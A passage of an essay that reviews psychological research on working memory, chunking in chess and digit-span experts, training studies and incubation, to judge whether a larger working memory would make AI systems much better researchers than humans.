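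Ackerman, Beier and Boyle (2005), in *Working Memory and Intelligence*, pooled 86 samples and found a much lower average correlation, 0.48. The square of a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which here is only 23 per cent. Two groups of critics replied the same year. Kane and colleagues analysed 14 data sets covering more than 3,100 young adults and found a correlation of 0.72, which means that about half of the variation is shared. Oberauer and colleagues reanalysed Ackerman and colleagues' data and found a correlation of 0.85, which raises the share to 72 per cent.

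The gap comes largely from what each group correlated. Ackerman and colleagues started from pairs of individual tests, and every test also measures things peculiar to it, such as skill with digits. The critics used latent variables, which means estimating an ability from what several different tests of it have in common. Suppose two abilities correlate at 0.7, and each test correlates at 0.8 with the ability it is supposed to measure. If nothing else links the tests, their scores will correlate at

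0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.45,

which is close to Ackerman's figure even though the abilities themselves are much more closely related. The critics probably have the better of this argument if the question is about the underlying abilities. But all three groups agreed that working memory and intelligence are not the same thing.

It is also unclear whether the size of the store is what matters. Repeating digits backwards takes the same storage as repeating them forwards, plus some rearranging, but performance on the backward test is almost twice as closely related to intelligence. Oberauer, Süß and colleagues (2008), in *Which working memory functions predict intelligence?*, found that tests of relating pieces of information to one another predicted reasoning at least as well as tests of storing and processing them. However, Unsworth and Engle, in *On the Division of Short-Term and Working Memory*,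 reviewed plain span tests and versions that add a second task, and concluded that both largely measure the same basic processes.

### Why a correlation does not show what a larger store would do

Scores on working memory and reasoning tests could be correlated because a larger working memory improves reasoning. They could also be correlated because something else, such as motivation or the ability to ignore distractions, improves both scores, or because good reasoners find better strategies for the memory test. If either of the last two is the whole explanation, enlarging working memory would not improve reasoning.

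Another problem is that these studies compare people who differ by only an item or two, since most people can hold three to five chunks. Even if the extra item does cause the better reasoning, it doesn't follow that a mind with room for sixteen items would reason far better still, because sixteen is far outside the range studied.

Some researchers hoped to settle the question by looking at harder test problems. They reasoned that if capacity is the cause, scores on the problems that need the most capacity should correlate most strongly with working memory. Frischkorn and Oberauer (2021), in *Intelligence test items varying in capacity demands cannot be used to test*, checked this reasoning by simulating three models built with capacity as the cause. The models could produce almost any pattern of correlations, so the pattern in real data can't show whether capacity is the cause.

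Experiments are more informative. Hagemann and colleagues gave 60 students 18 matrix problems each while a metronome beat once a second. One group had to say a random digit at every beat, which takes constant attention to avoid a pattern. Another group counted from one to four repeatedly, a third tapped keys in a fixed order, and the last ignored the metronome. Only the students who produced random digits did worse on the matrices. The difference between them and the others explained 15 per cent of the variation in scores.

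In a second study, the researchers used the same distractions but replaced the matrices with working-memory tests, and the distractions explained 40 per cent. If matrix problems measured only working memory, the two figures should have been about the same. So working memory seems to affect reasoning, but much less than the highest correlations suggest. The experiment also reduced working memory, whereas the argument for superhuman AI depends on the effect of adding it. A person might fail a problem with room for two items in working memory, solve it with room for four, and gain nothing from room for eight.

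### What training studies found

The obvious test would be to enlarge somebody's working memory and then measure their reasoning. Psychologists have tried to do this with training, often using a task called dual n-back. The participant follows two streams of items at once, usually one seen and one heard, and says whether each new item matches the one *n* steps earlier in the same stream.

In 2008 Jaeggi and colleagues had people practise the n-back task for about 25 minutes a day, for between 8 and 19 days. Compared with people who did no training, the trained groups improved on both digit span and matrix problems, and people who trained for longer gained more on the matrices. Others then failed to repeat the result. In 2013 Redick and colleagues ran 20 training sessions and compared the trained group with one that practised a visual search task and one that did nothing. The trained group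 got much better at n-back, but its scores fell on six of eight tests of fluid intelligence.

The largest summary that Hagemann and colleagues describe is a 2016 meta-analysis by Melby-Lervåg and colleagues, which pooled 87 studies. It measures effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people normally differ from one another. Training improved performance by about 0.8 on the trained task or very similar ones, and by about 0.3 on other tests of working memory. It improved performance by less than 0.1 on average on tests of verbal and nonverbal ability, reading comprehension and arithmetic.

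Later trials mostly agree. In *Working memory training in healthy young adults*, participants who trained online for six weeks did no better on other tests than people who had practised something else or nothing. Żelechowska, Sarzyńska and Nęcka (2017), in *Working Memory Training for Schoolchildren Improves Working Memory*, tested 69 children aged 8 to 10. Ten sessions improved the trained children's working memory but not their intelligence scores. Some readings of the evidence are more favourable. For example, the review *Working Memory Training in Schizophrenia and Healthy Populations* cites several studies in support of wider benefits. But according to *Reliable gains?*, many studies that looked for gains in fluid intelligence had too few participants to detect them reliably.

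The training hardly enlarged working memory, so these results don't show that a larger store would be useless. People became very good at the exercise and slightly better at other memory tests. Still, if the figure from Kane and colleagues is given a simple causal reading, raising working memory by one standard deviation would raise fluid intelligence by 0.72 standard deviations. A gain of 0.3 in working memory should then have raised intelligence by about 0.2, more than twice what the meta-analysis found. This is some evidence against the simple causal reading, but it isn't very strong, because even the gain of 0.3 may come from practice on similar-looking tests.

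Practice, the main method researchers have tried, doesn't enlarge working memory by much. An engineer who could change a mind's design would have other methods.

### Whether the limit is an arbitrary setting

Liron Shapira (2019), in *Is there a simple parameter that controls human working memory capacity*, suggested that the limit is a setting that evolution happened to leave "tragically low". Most arguments that minds could be much better than ours rely on there being no known barrier just above human level. Shapira wanted an argument based on a particular change. The idea is to find the brain structures that hold the current contents of working memory, work out how many copies of some basic storage unit they contain, and imagine a brain with more. To illustrate how tight the limit is, Shapira mentioned how annoying it is to take in a new concept from a single 100-word sentence, compared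 with a longer and gentler explanation.

The proposal assumes that such a unit exists. According to Hagemann and colleagues, there is little agreement about what limits working memory. Some researchers think that items fade with time, others that they share a fixed pool of a mental resource, and others that the links between items interfere with one another. If working memory has slots, adding slots might well enlarge it. But if items interfere, extra storage won't help much unless the brain also gets better at keeping them apart. A small store might even be useful, since a mind that can combine only a few factors has to look for simple explanations, and these often hold up better in new situations than ones that fit every detail of past experience. This idea is rather speculative, and it would matter less to a machine that could test its explanations on plenty of new data.

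People discussing Shapira's post soon brought up chimpanzees, because some chimpanzees seem to beat humans at a memory test. Numerals appear briefly on a touch screen, blank squares cover them, and the player has to touch the squares in numerical order. A chimpanzee called Ayumu did better than the human volunteers when the numerals appeared for only a fraction of a second. If chimpanzees do have larger working memories than humans, perhaps our ancestors traded some of theirs for other abilities.

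The comparison has several flaws. It matched human volunteers against the two best chimpanzees, Ayumu and Ai, who had more trials and had apparently practised a similar task for years. At the shortest setting, the numerals vanished in about the time a person takes to move their eyes, so the volunteers may have been too slow to read them. When the numerals stayed up longest, people did nearly as well as Ayumu and better than Ai. The difference seems to reflect speed and practice more than the size of working memory.

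The comparison with chimpanzees doesn't seem to support Shapira's argument, although some participants in the discussion thought it still did. They reasoned that if people are much cleverer than chimpanzees but have the same tiny working memory, working memory must be what is holding people back. However, if two species have similar working memories and only one of them builds computers, something else must explain most of the difference. A larger working memory might still help people, but the comparison gives no reason to think so.

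The evolutionary objection is more serious. If a larger working memory were useful and had few drawbacks, natural selection would probably have produced one. Shapira replies that the existing capacity met the species' needs and could increase within a couple of thousand generations under selection pressure. This is plausible, because hunter-gatherers would have had little use for the ability to follow a five-way interaction between variables, and selection favours traits that lead to more surviving children, not better ideas. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, makes the same distinction and notes that the mathematician John von Neumann, whom many people considered the cleverest person alive, had only one child.

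A larger working memory might also have required too much energy or too large a head. The brain uses roughly 20 per cent of the body's energy, and a bigger head makes birth more difficult. Neither problem would apply to a machine. Yudkowsky doubts that head size is a hard barrier even for people, since some have larger heads than average and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans.

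But Yudkowsky also infers that most of the difference between early hominids and humans must lie in better algorithms, and this inference does carry over to machines. Evolution can change the size of an organ quickly, so if a larger brain had been enough to make an early hominid human, the change would have taken much less than five million years. Better algorithms in turn made a larger brain worth its energy. A larger working memory may similarly give little benefit until the rest of the mind can use it.

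### Choosing what to combine

The reason is partly arithmetic. A set of *n* items has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and 2^*n* subsets, including the empty set and the single items.

| Items held at once | Pairs | All subsets | Subsets of two or more items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 16 | 11 |
| 8 | 28 | 256 | 247 |
| 16 | 120 | 65,536 | 65,519 |

Going from 4 items to 16 multiplies the number of pairs by 20 and the number of groupings of two or more items by nearly 6,000. Each extra item roughly doubles the number of groupings, but it need not double a mind's intelligence, because a grouping is of no use until the mind considers it. If each took a tenth of a second, a mind could work through the 11 groupings of 4 items in about a second and the 247 groupings of 8 items in 25 seconds. The 65,519 groupings of 16 items would take almost two hours, and nearly all of them would be worthless.

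A mind with a larger working memory therefore needs a good way to decide which items belong together. Otherwise it can hold sixteen items at once but doesn't know which combinations to examine. If items interfere with one another, it also has to keep 120 pairs apart, compared with 6 for a mind that holds four items.

Some computer models of the mind make this choice explicit. Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, describes one, LIDA, in which small pieces of code compete to bring part of the current situation to the system's attention, and the winner determines what the system does next. Sotala suggests that an AI could let several win. Each would start its own line of thought, all of them would share what they learned, and a supervising process would divide the computing power between them. This would partly overcome the limit without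 enlarging any single store, though the supervisor would still have to judge which lines of thought were worth pursuing.

### Larger mental simulations

Sotala's main argument for the value of a larger working memory concerns prediction. People often predict events by simulating them in their heads. The psychologist Gary Klein, who studies how experts make decisions, found that these simulations tend to involve no more than about three causes and six steps. Klein suspected that working memory sets this limit.

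Even a simulation this small can be useful. One of Klein's subjects, a professor, predicted how the Polish economy would change as the country moved from socialism to a market economy, using only inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange. The predictions were fairly accurate. Less sophisticated experts could name only two of these factors, couldn't build a simulation and relied mostly on ideology. Unemployment rose more slowly than the professor expected because the government was slower to close unproductive plants than it had promised. Sotala points out that adding a variable for the government's caution might have improved the model considerably.

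The other evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues. Its best participants, the "superforecasters", outperformed professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified data. Sotala reports their results as Brier scores, which penalise a forecast for its distance from what happened. On a yes-or-no question where the forecaster gave the correct answer a probability *p*, the score is

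2(1 − *p*)².

A perfect forecast scores 0, answering 50 per cent every time scores 0.5, and complete confidence in the wrong answer scores 2. At the end of the first year the superforecasters averaged 0.25, the score of someone who always gave the right answer a probability of about 65 per cent. The other participants averaged 0.37, equivalent to about 57 per cent. By the end of the second year the superforecasters had reached 0.07, equivalent to about 81 per cent. They also forecast events 300 days away more accurately than the others forecast events 100 days away.

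Sotala suggests that superforecasters are accurate because they consider more possibilities than most people do, and that an AI with a larger working memory could consider even more. It could also make its simulations explicit, so that it could inspect them and correct them when a forecast failed. Superforecasters' final judgments often rest on a feeling. One listed several reasons why Saudi Arabia might or might not support cuts in oil production, then concluded that it "feels no-ish, 80%". The forecast was right, but the feeling behind it would be hard to check or improve.

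This is reasonable evidence that better prediction is possible, but weaker evidence about working memory. The superforecasters had human working memories, and improved through practice, knowledge, teamwork and a great deal of effort. Sotala thinks they probably didn't consider vastly more factors than the other participants, and infers that a few extra variables can make a big difference. It could just as well mean that choosing the right variables matters more than having room for many. Easier questions in the second year may also explain part of the fall from 0.25 to 0.07.

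Prediction also has limits that no amount of working memory will remove. Small errors in the starting measurements grow over time, as they do in weather forecasts, and looking further ahead can require exponentially more data. Sotala accepts this but replies that people may be far from these limits. That seems right, and the limits may matter less for designing AI than for predicting politics, because a researcher can usually run an experiment when a prediction is too uncertain.

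Existing computer models include tens of thousands of variables, but human working memory, as Sotala warns, is not the same thing as computer memory. If engineers simulated a human brain and gave the simulation ten times as much computer memory, the simulated person would still lose track of a five-way interaction. Differences between people's working memories may depend on how well they separate relevant from irrelevant information, which in turn may depend on how the brain's network is organised. To lift the limit, engineers would have to redesign that organisation, and they don't yet know how it works.

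Sotala was nevertheless fairly optimistic about how quickly AI might manage something similar, because better software might come mostly from theoretical and mathematical work, and a learning system seemed able to master mathematics. Sotala was right about mathematics, but improving a neural network still takes a lot of trial and error.

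## Chunking, practice and writing: how people work around the limit

People can hold only about four items in mind, but a strong chess player can look at a board with 25 pieces for five seconds and then set most of them up again from memory. The usual explanation is that the player remembers familiar groups of pieces, each of which counts as a single item, or chunk. If AI researchers can do the same with the parts of a neural network, the limit on working memory restricts them much less than you would expect from laboratory tests.

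### Recoding a string of digits

Suppose somebody reads out these eleven digits at one per second:

3 4 9 2 1 9 4 3 8 9 6

Most people can't repeat that many. But a keen runner who knows some history might split the string into 3492, 1943 and 896. The runner recognises 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile in 1980. 1943 is a year towards the end of the Second World War, and 896 could be the age of a very old man, 89.6 years. That leaves three things to remember. To repeat the string, the runner recalls each one in turn and converts it back into digits.

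These codes come from a student whose memory Chase and Ericsson studied for two years (*Skilled Memory*, 1980). They worked only because the student already knew about running times, dates and ages. Someone who doesn't follow athletics would hear 3492 as four separate digits.

People can sometimes chunk by applying a rule instead of drawing on memorized facts. Norris, Kalm and Hall (2019), in *Chunking and Redintegration in Verbal Short-Term Memory*, recount how a man named Smith taught himself to translate binary digits into octal ones (0 to 7), three at a time, so that 101 became 5. Three binary digits have 2³ = 8 combinations, one for each octal digit, so the translation loses no information. Smith could remember about 12 octal digits, and therefore about 36 binary ones.

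### From 7 digits to 80

The running student was Steve Faloon, whom Anders Ericsson describes as an ordinary undergraduate in Nautilus' *Not all practice makes perfect*. *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (Ericsson, Chase and Faloon, 1980) reported that his digit span rose from 7 to 79 after more than 230 hours of practice. Chase and Ericsson's fuller report gives a span of about 80 after about 250 hours over 25 months.

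In each session an experimenter read out random digits at one per second. If Faloon repeated the list correctly, the next list was one digit longer, and if he made a mistake it was one digit shorter. After each list he described what he had been thinking. On the fourth day he said he had reached his limit. On the fifth he began to hear groups of digits as running times, and his span jumped. Another participant, who never found such a system, hardly improved and gave up after a couple of weeks. By about the hundredth session Faloon was coding 95 per cent of the digits he heard, mostly as running times and about a quarter of them as ages.

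Chase and Ericsson tested whether the codes mattered by giving him lists that he couldn't turn into running times. His span fell from an average of 15.9 digits earlier that week to 12.7. It would probably have fallen further if he hadn't adapted. For example, 564 can't be a time, because no minute has 64 seconds, so he stored it as 6:04 and remembered that he had converted it. A few days later the researchers gave him lists made up entirely of possible running times, and his span rose from 15.3 to 19.5.

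Faloon's short-term store does not seem to have grown. After three months of practice he could still repeat only about six consonants. His groups almost always had three or four digits, and he never put more than four groups in a cluster. In one test he had to recite the alphabet for 20 seconds before recalling the list, which should wipe out anything he was still repeating to himself. He lost little more than the last group, because the rest was already in long-term memory. By the end of the study he could recall over 90 per cent of the digits from an hour's session.

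This study followed only one person, whose hobby happened to help him. But Chase and Ericsson also describe two students who reached 14 digits in 1929 after about 50 hours, and Faloon's early progress was much like theirs, so he was probably not exceptional. His results also resemble those of working memory training, with a large gain on the practised material and very little elsewhere. In his case, though, the researchers could see that the gain didn't carry over to letters because the great deal he had learned was all specific to digits.

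### Chess positions, real and random

Chess is a better comparison with research, because a chess player has to decide how to move the pieces as well as remember where they are. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that masters consider about as many possible moves as weaker players do, perhaps fewer, but that the moves they consider are better. Masters could also rebuild a position almost perfectly after seeing it for five seconds.

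Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the memory test with a master, a good amateur and a beginner. The positions came from the middle of real games and had 24 to 26 pieces. After looking at a position for five seconds, the master put about 16 pieces on the right squares, the amateur about eight and the beginner about four. Chase and Simon then scattered the same pieces at random. The master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

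To find the chunks, Chase and Simon timed the players as they put the pieces down. They counted a pause of more than two seconds as the start of a new chunk, assuming that the player was retrieving another group from memory. The master's first chunk averaged 3.8 pieces and the beginner's 2.4. Over three quarters of the master's chunks belonged to three familiar types, such as a chain of pawns or a castled king. The master also recalled more chunks, nearly eight per position compared with about five, although under the theory everyone should recall the same number. Chase and Simon suggested that the master might be grouping chunks into larger structures, or filling gaps by working out where pieces usually stand.

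The result for random positions became a textbook fact, but stronger players do have a small advantage on them. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected 13 experiments and found that the strongest players beat the weakest on random boards in all but one, Chase and Simon's own study. A player rated 400 points higher on the Elo scale, which ranks chess players, recalls about one more piece on a random board and about five more on one from a real game. Gobet and Simon's explanation is that random boards contain a few familiar patterns by chance, and someone who knows more patterns will spot more of them.

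Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, found the same thing outside chess. Experts recalled scrambled material better in 49 of 55 experiments. The average correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41, or 0.29 after a correction for unpublished studies with weak results. In the six studies that used computer programs with their lines in random order, the correlation was 0.36. So the theory of chunks is still well supported after the correction, and it applies to programmers as well as chess players.

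### Templates and long-term working memory

Herbert Simon and colleagues estimated that a chess master knows around 50,000 chunks, roughly the number of words an educated person knows. The psychologist Dennis Holding thought the true number was much smaller, because a player might store a pattern once and recognise it anywhere on the board. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of Random and Distorted Chess Positions*, tested this with mirror images. Flipping a position left to right preserves every attack and defence, and hardly ever changes who is winning. Masters replaced only 63 per cent of the pieces on flipped boards, compared with 77 per cent on unflipped ones. This suggests that most chunks include the exact squares, and so that an expert's knowledge is surprisingly specific. Masters still did far better on flipped boards than anyone does on random ones.

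The original theory did not explain why masters recall so many chunks, or why interruptions do less damage than they should if the chunks are all in working memory. Gobet and Simon proposed that frequently used chunks grow into templates. A template has a fixed core of about a dozen pieces, typical of some well-known opening, plus slots that the player can quickly fill with the details of the position on the board. A master who recognises the type of position already knows most of it and needs to note only what is different.

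Learning a template may take hours, and Gobet and Simon expect a master to have several thousand. If a master had 3,000 templates and each took three hours to learn, the total would be 9,000 hours. These figures are only illustrative, but the total is close to the 10,000 hours of practice that Simon and Chase once proposed for reaching a high level of expertise.

The other main theory, which Chase and Ericsson developed from their work with Faloon, is that working memory in effect expands with skill because experts learn to store information in long-term memory and retrieve it almost at once. This requires a retrieval structure, a well-practised arrangement of places to put information, such as Faloon's clusters of groups. Ericsson and the psychologist Walter Kintsch later called this long-term working memory. The theory easily explains why reciting the alphabet did so little harm. The Psychonomic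 Society's *Knowledge is still power* notes that psychologists still disagree about how chess experts gain their advantage. But on either theory, the extra capacity comes from long-term memory, and experts have to build it separately for each kind of material.

### Whether a chunk frees room for anything else

A researcher needs to hold the familiar parts of a problem in mind and still have room for the unfamiliar ones, so it matters whether chunks take up less space in memory. They might instead help people repair a fading memory, a process psychologists call redintegration, as when someone half-remembers a word and fills in the rest from long-term memory. Either way, people would recall the chunk itself better, but they would recall the *other* items on the list better only if chunks save space.

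Norris and colleagues ran six experiments with 28 people in each. When the familiar groups were pairs of words, the results looked like repair. With groups of three, memory for the rest of the list also improved, which suggests that chunking saved space. They explain the difference by proposing that recoding has a downside, which outweighs the benefit for pairs. Thalmann, Souza and Oberauer (2019), in *How does chunking help working memory?*, found that a chunk early in a list improved memory for unrelated items, while a chunk at the end did not. This makes sense if a chunk frees space only for what comes after it.

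Chunking can considerably increase how much people recall when they can't rehearse. According to *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, a review of work by Chen and Cowan, people who have to keep talking during the test recall about three chunks, whether each is a single word or a well-learned pair. They therefore recall about twice as many words when the chunks are pairs.

A computer model supports the same conclusion. In *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity*, a simulated brain circuit learns to store two similar colours together, leaving room for a third. Neuroscience News' *Brain's Working Memory Limits Tied to Learning, Not Just Capacity* reports that the model's builder, Soni, compared it with a version that had plenty of storage but could not chunk. Soni concluded that learning matters more to working memory than capacity does. One simulated circuit is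 weak evidence about people and weaker evidence about machines in general, but it gives some reason to doubt that extra storage would help by itself.

### What this does to the bottleneck argument

Experts' use of memory is some evidence against the claim that working memory holds researchers back. Ericsson and Charness (1994), in *Expert Performance*, conclude that practice gives people skills that circumvent basic limits on working memory. An experienced engineer thinks of a network as a standard design with two unusual features, which fit easily in working memory, rather than as thousands of separate choices.

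Chunks also help people choose what to combine, which gets harder as storage grows. The chess masters De Groot studied didn't search more moves than other players, because recognising the position suggested good ones. Without learned patterns, a mind with a large store would be more like a beginner with an excellent memory.

But the workaround takes years. Ericsson and Charness describe elite performers who practised daily for more than a decade. AI research methods change every few years, so some of what a researcher learns over a decade will be out of date by the end of it.

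Chunks are also least useful for new structures, and finding new structures is a large part of design. A chunk forms when the same things occur together repeatedly. *Revisiting Hebb*, a review of learning by repetition, describes experiments in which only every other item of a list stayed the same from one presentation to the next, and people learned nothing from the repetition. The parts of a new network design are often familiar, but they are combined in a new way, so no chunk has formed for the combination. Chunks also save space only because the person stops thinking about what is inside them. If an engineer treats the training algorithm as a single unit, and one of its settings interacts badly with the new data, the engineer has to go back to keeping track of separate variables.

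*Mathematical expertise* (Meier, Gross and colleagues, 2023) is evidence against the idea that a large stock of familiar patterns makes people rigid. The study compared 115 people who had at least a bachelor's degree in mathematics with 109 people from subjects such as history and law. The mathematicians recalled about 17 of 24 numbers from Pascal's triangle, a well-known pattern of numbers, and the others recalled about 13. With the numbers shuffled, both groups recalled between seven and eight. The mathematicians were also far better at finding several different solutions to a mathematical problem, though some of that advantage comes from knowing mathematics. They were no more creative than the others at ordinary tasks like thinking of uses for a tin can.

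Most new designs also change only a small part of an old one. Chunking probably lets people work around much of the limit for such designs, but much less of it when several new parts interact. The argument's third step, that people have not already worked around most of the limit, is therefore true of some research but false of much of the rest.

Even where chunking works well, a larger store might still be valuable, because the two could multiply. Faloon put up to four digits in a group and up to four groups in a cluster. If he had also been able to keep track of four clusters, that would have made

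4 × 4 × 4 = 64 digits,

which is not far from what he achieved. A mind that could handle eight at every level would manage 8 × 8 × 8 = 512. Doubling the store would multiply the total by eight. This is a best case, since the mind would have to learn all those larger groups, and remembering 512 digits is not the same as understanding how they affect one another. But it does mean that the success of chunking is no proof that the size of the store doesn't matter.

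### Paper, time and universality

Writing things down is another, much older workaround. Long multiplication on paper requires holding only a couple of digits and a carry in mind at a time, however large the numbers are. A diagram or spreadsheet likewise lets people work on a design without holding all of it in mind. AI agents can keep written notes too.

Writing can even get round the limit on relating several variables, at least for some problems. There is a mechanical way to find the five-way interactions that people couldn't describe from a chart. Subtract the 32 bars in pairs that differ only in the first variable, which leaves 16 differences. Subtract those in pairs that differ only in the second, which leaves eight, and carry on until one number remains. If it is zero, there is no five-way interaction. The whole procedure takes

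16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 31 subtractions,

and nobody has to think about more than two numbers at once.

In *The Beginning of Infinity*, the physicist David Deutsch draws the very strong conclusion from such facts that people are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that anyone can understand. The theory of computation offers some support. A universal computer can run any program if it has enough time and memory, and a person with a pencil and endless paper can carry out the same steps by hand. A patient person could therefore work out anything a superhuman AI could. On this view, minds can differ in speed and memory, both of which people can extend with tools, but no kind of intelligence is higher than ours.

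This may well be true given unlimited time, but it is a very poor guide to what anyone will get done. At one step per second, a person would need nearly 32 years to carry out a billion steps, which an ordinary computer chip can do in about a second. The argument from computation also wrongly implies that following the steps of a thought is enough to understand it. Someone could in principle work through every calculation in a language model by hand and still have no idea why it gave the answer it did.

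Someone using the method of subtraction still has to know which five variables to look at. A design with ten variables has 252 different sets of five. At 31 subtractions per set and five seconds per subtraction, checking them all would take nearly 11 hours, not counting the time to average over the other five variables. A computer could do this almost instantly, but the researcher has to suspect an interaction before asking the computer to look for one, and real designs have far more than ten variables.

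Even if people could eventually reach any thought, differences of quantity can decide what happens in practice, so an AI could be superhuman without having thoughts that are forever beyond us. An idea that would take a human researcher a thousand years of paperwork is effectively out of reach for building a successor. Deutsch's view, if right, gives some reason to think a human-level system could eventually understand any design it needed to, but no reason to think it would do so soon.

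### Which parts of AI research build expertise

Sotala emphasises that people need feedback as well as practice to build a useful library of patterns, because without feedback they may go on repeating the same mistakes. In some professions, experienced people are hardly better than beginners. Sotala reproduces a list by the psychologist James Shanteau that puts weather forecasters, chess masters, physicists and mathematicians among the good performers, and stockbrokers, intelligence analysts, parole officers and behavioural researchers among the bad. Weather forecasters face much the same task every day and soon learn whether it rained, whereas intelligence analysts face a different question each time and may never find out the answer.

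Sotala also cites Gary Klein and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who, after years of disagreeing about expert intuition, agreed that it is trustworthy only if the field has stable regularities and the expert has had long practice with fast, clear feedback. Firefighting meets these conditions fairly well, but predicting the price of an individual share doesn't, however long someone has been doing it.

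AI research has parts of both kinds. Anyone fixing a bug or speeding up code can run it and see the result, usually a clear one, within minutes. Small training experiments take longer and are noisier, but a researcher can still run many in a year. These are good conditions for learning patterns, so experienced people should have large libraries of them, and the limit on working memory should hinder them least in this work.

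Judging what will work in a full-size model is harder to practice. Faloon got through up to 55 lists in an hour when he started. If a training run takes three months, somebody who learned only from complete runs would need almost 14 years to see 55 results. Each run also changes many things at once, so researchers can't tell from a better model which changes helped. Choosing a research direction is even harder to practice, because the answer may take years and nobody finds out what would have happened if the team had chosen something else.

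Copies of an AI system could pool what they learned, but copying doesn't make a training run finish sooner or make its results easier to learn from. An AI system should therefore develop excellent intuition for code and small experiments well before it has good judgement about large ones, much as a person does.

A larger working memory should help researchers most with the decisions that have the poorest feedback, because there they have to rely on reasoning through unfamiliar factors. But those are also the decisions where it is hardest to learn which factors are worth holding in mind.

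## Incubation: what solving problems after a break shows

The mathematician Henri Poincaré was working out the properties of a new family of functions when he left home to join a geological excursion. The journey put mathematics out of his mind. As he boarded a bus at Coutances, he realised that the transformations he had used to define the functions were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry. He had no time to check, because he went straight on with a conversation, but he felt completely certain. In *L’Invention Mathématique*, he took such experiences as a sign that the mind can keep working on a problem unconsciously.

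In *The Art of Thought* (1926), the social psychologist Graham Wallas drew on Poincaré's account and divided creative work into four stages. During preparation, a person works on the problem deliberately, and during incubation they leave it alone. The idea arrives during illumination, and the person checks it during verification. Psychologists now also use "incubation" to mean the improvement in solving a problem that sometimes follows a break from it, which is what their experiments measure.

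Incubation matters to the argument from human limits because a break doesn't enlarge anyone's working memory. If somebody fails at a problem for an hour, goes for a walk and then solves it, they probably had enough working memory to solve it before the walk, and something else was stopping them.

Stories like Poincaré's are poor evidence on their own, since people rarely write about breaks that didn't lead to a solution. Gilhooly (2016), in *Incubation and Intuition in Creative Problem Solving*, adds that Poincaré was relying on memories nearly 30 years old, and that some other famous examples are false, including the story that the chemist Kekulé discovered the structure of benzene in a dream.

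### How much a break helps

*Incubation and interactivity in insight problem solving* describes an experiment by the psychologist Silveira with the cheap necklace problem. The solver has four chains of three links each and must join them into one closed necklace for no more than 15 cents. Opening a link costs 2 cents and closing one costs 3. The solution is to take one chain apart and use its three links to join the other three chains, which costs 3 × (2 + 3) = 15 cents. The more obvious plan of joining the four chains end to end takes four joins and costs 4 × 5 = 20 cents.

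Silveira let people get stuck and then interrupted them with a short questionnaire. Those who returned to the problem after four hours solved it more often than those who went straight back. Extra working memory would be little use here, because it would let someone compare more ways of joining the chains end to end, but all of them cost 20 cents.

In the standard experiment, one group takes a break and the other doesn't, but both spend the same total time on the problem, so any difference between them should come from the break. *Does Incubation Enhance Problem Solving?* (Sio and Ormerod, 2009) pooled 117 such studies. Gilhooly reports that the average benefit was 0.29 standard deviations. At that size, a random person from the group with a break would do better than a random person from the other group about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the break made no difference.

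The benefit was larger, about 0.65, for divergent tasks, which have many possible answers, such as thinking of unusual uses for a brick. Breaks helped less with puzzles that have one answer and need a sudden change of approach. Sio and Ormerod also found that breaks helped more after a longer period of work, and less when people spent the break on something demanding. With word puzzles, an easy task during the break worked better than resting.

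*Exploration of impact of incubation on creativity* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024), a later meta-analysis of 52 studies of creative tasks, found an average benefit of 0.39 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.25 to 0.53). But the benefit did not depend on how demanding the task in the break was, which contradicts the earlier result. So breaks seem to help a little on average, but it is much less clear what people should do during them.

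### Getting a wrong idea out of the way

A break may help because it gives people time to forget a bad approach. In word-puzzle experiments, including a well-known set in 1991, Steven Smith and Steven Blankenship gave people misleading clues that made the puzzles harder, and found that a break then helped. Without such clues, breaks may not help with this kind of puzzle. In a large online experiment with anagrams and word associations, researchers found no benefit from breaks until they added misdirection.

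Smith and Beda (2019), in *Old Problems in New Contexts*, tested the idea more directly in two experiments, one with 146 students and the other with 120. Each puzzle had three words, and the answer was a fourth word that goes with all of them. For *luck*, *belly* and *pie*, the answer is *pot*. The students had already memorised a misleading partner for each word (*fortune*, *fat* and *chart*) while looking at a photograph of an unrelated place, and the puzzle appeared over the same photograph. At the first attempt, the students solved 42 per cent of the puzzles in one experiment and 44 per cent in the other, compared with a normal rate of 60 per cent.

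The students then tried each puzzle again, either almost immediately or two to three minutes later, with the puzzle shown over either the old photograph or a new one. After the delay, they solved more of the puzzles they had failed the first time. A new photograph also helped, but only after the delay. Smith and Beda argue that unconscious work can't explain the benefit of a new photograph, because there would have been just as much time for it with either photograph. But the effect of the new photograph was small, at about 0.2 standard deviations, and its dependence on the delay was statistically significant only when they combined the two experiments.

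A break may help even if people don't forget the wrong idea. Gilhooly describes an experiment by Segal in which a break helped people who felt stuck on a geometry puzzle. It made no clear difference whether the break lasted 4 minutes or 12, or whether people spent it doing a crossword or browsing newspapers. Segal concluded that people only need to take their attention off the problem for a while.

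Smith and Beda planted the wrong ideas in their experiments, so the results show that a break can work this way but not how often it does in real research. An engineer's wrong ideas usually come from years of experience. The familiar patterns that help experts work around the limit on working memory can also repeatedly suggest the same unhelpful approach, and a larger working memory would not prevent this.

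### Chance cues and rest

Another explanation is that an unsolved problem stays accessible in memory, so people notice useful cues during the break. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) note in *The incubation effect of creative thinking* that, on this theory, people should benefit most from such cues if the break begins after they reach a dead end.

Cues can help. In one test, people who received a story with a similar solution did better than people who only took a break from the problem. But the story helped no more when it came after the problem than before it, which is some evidence against the idea that being stuck makes people especially good at spotting clues. Smith and Beda's new photographs also contained no obvious hints. If cues do explain some incubation, a machine could get the same benefit by keeping a list of its unsolved problems and checking new information against it.

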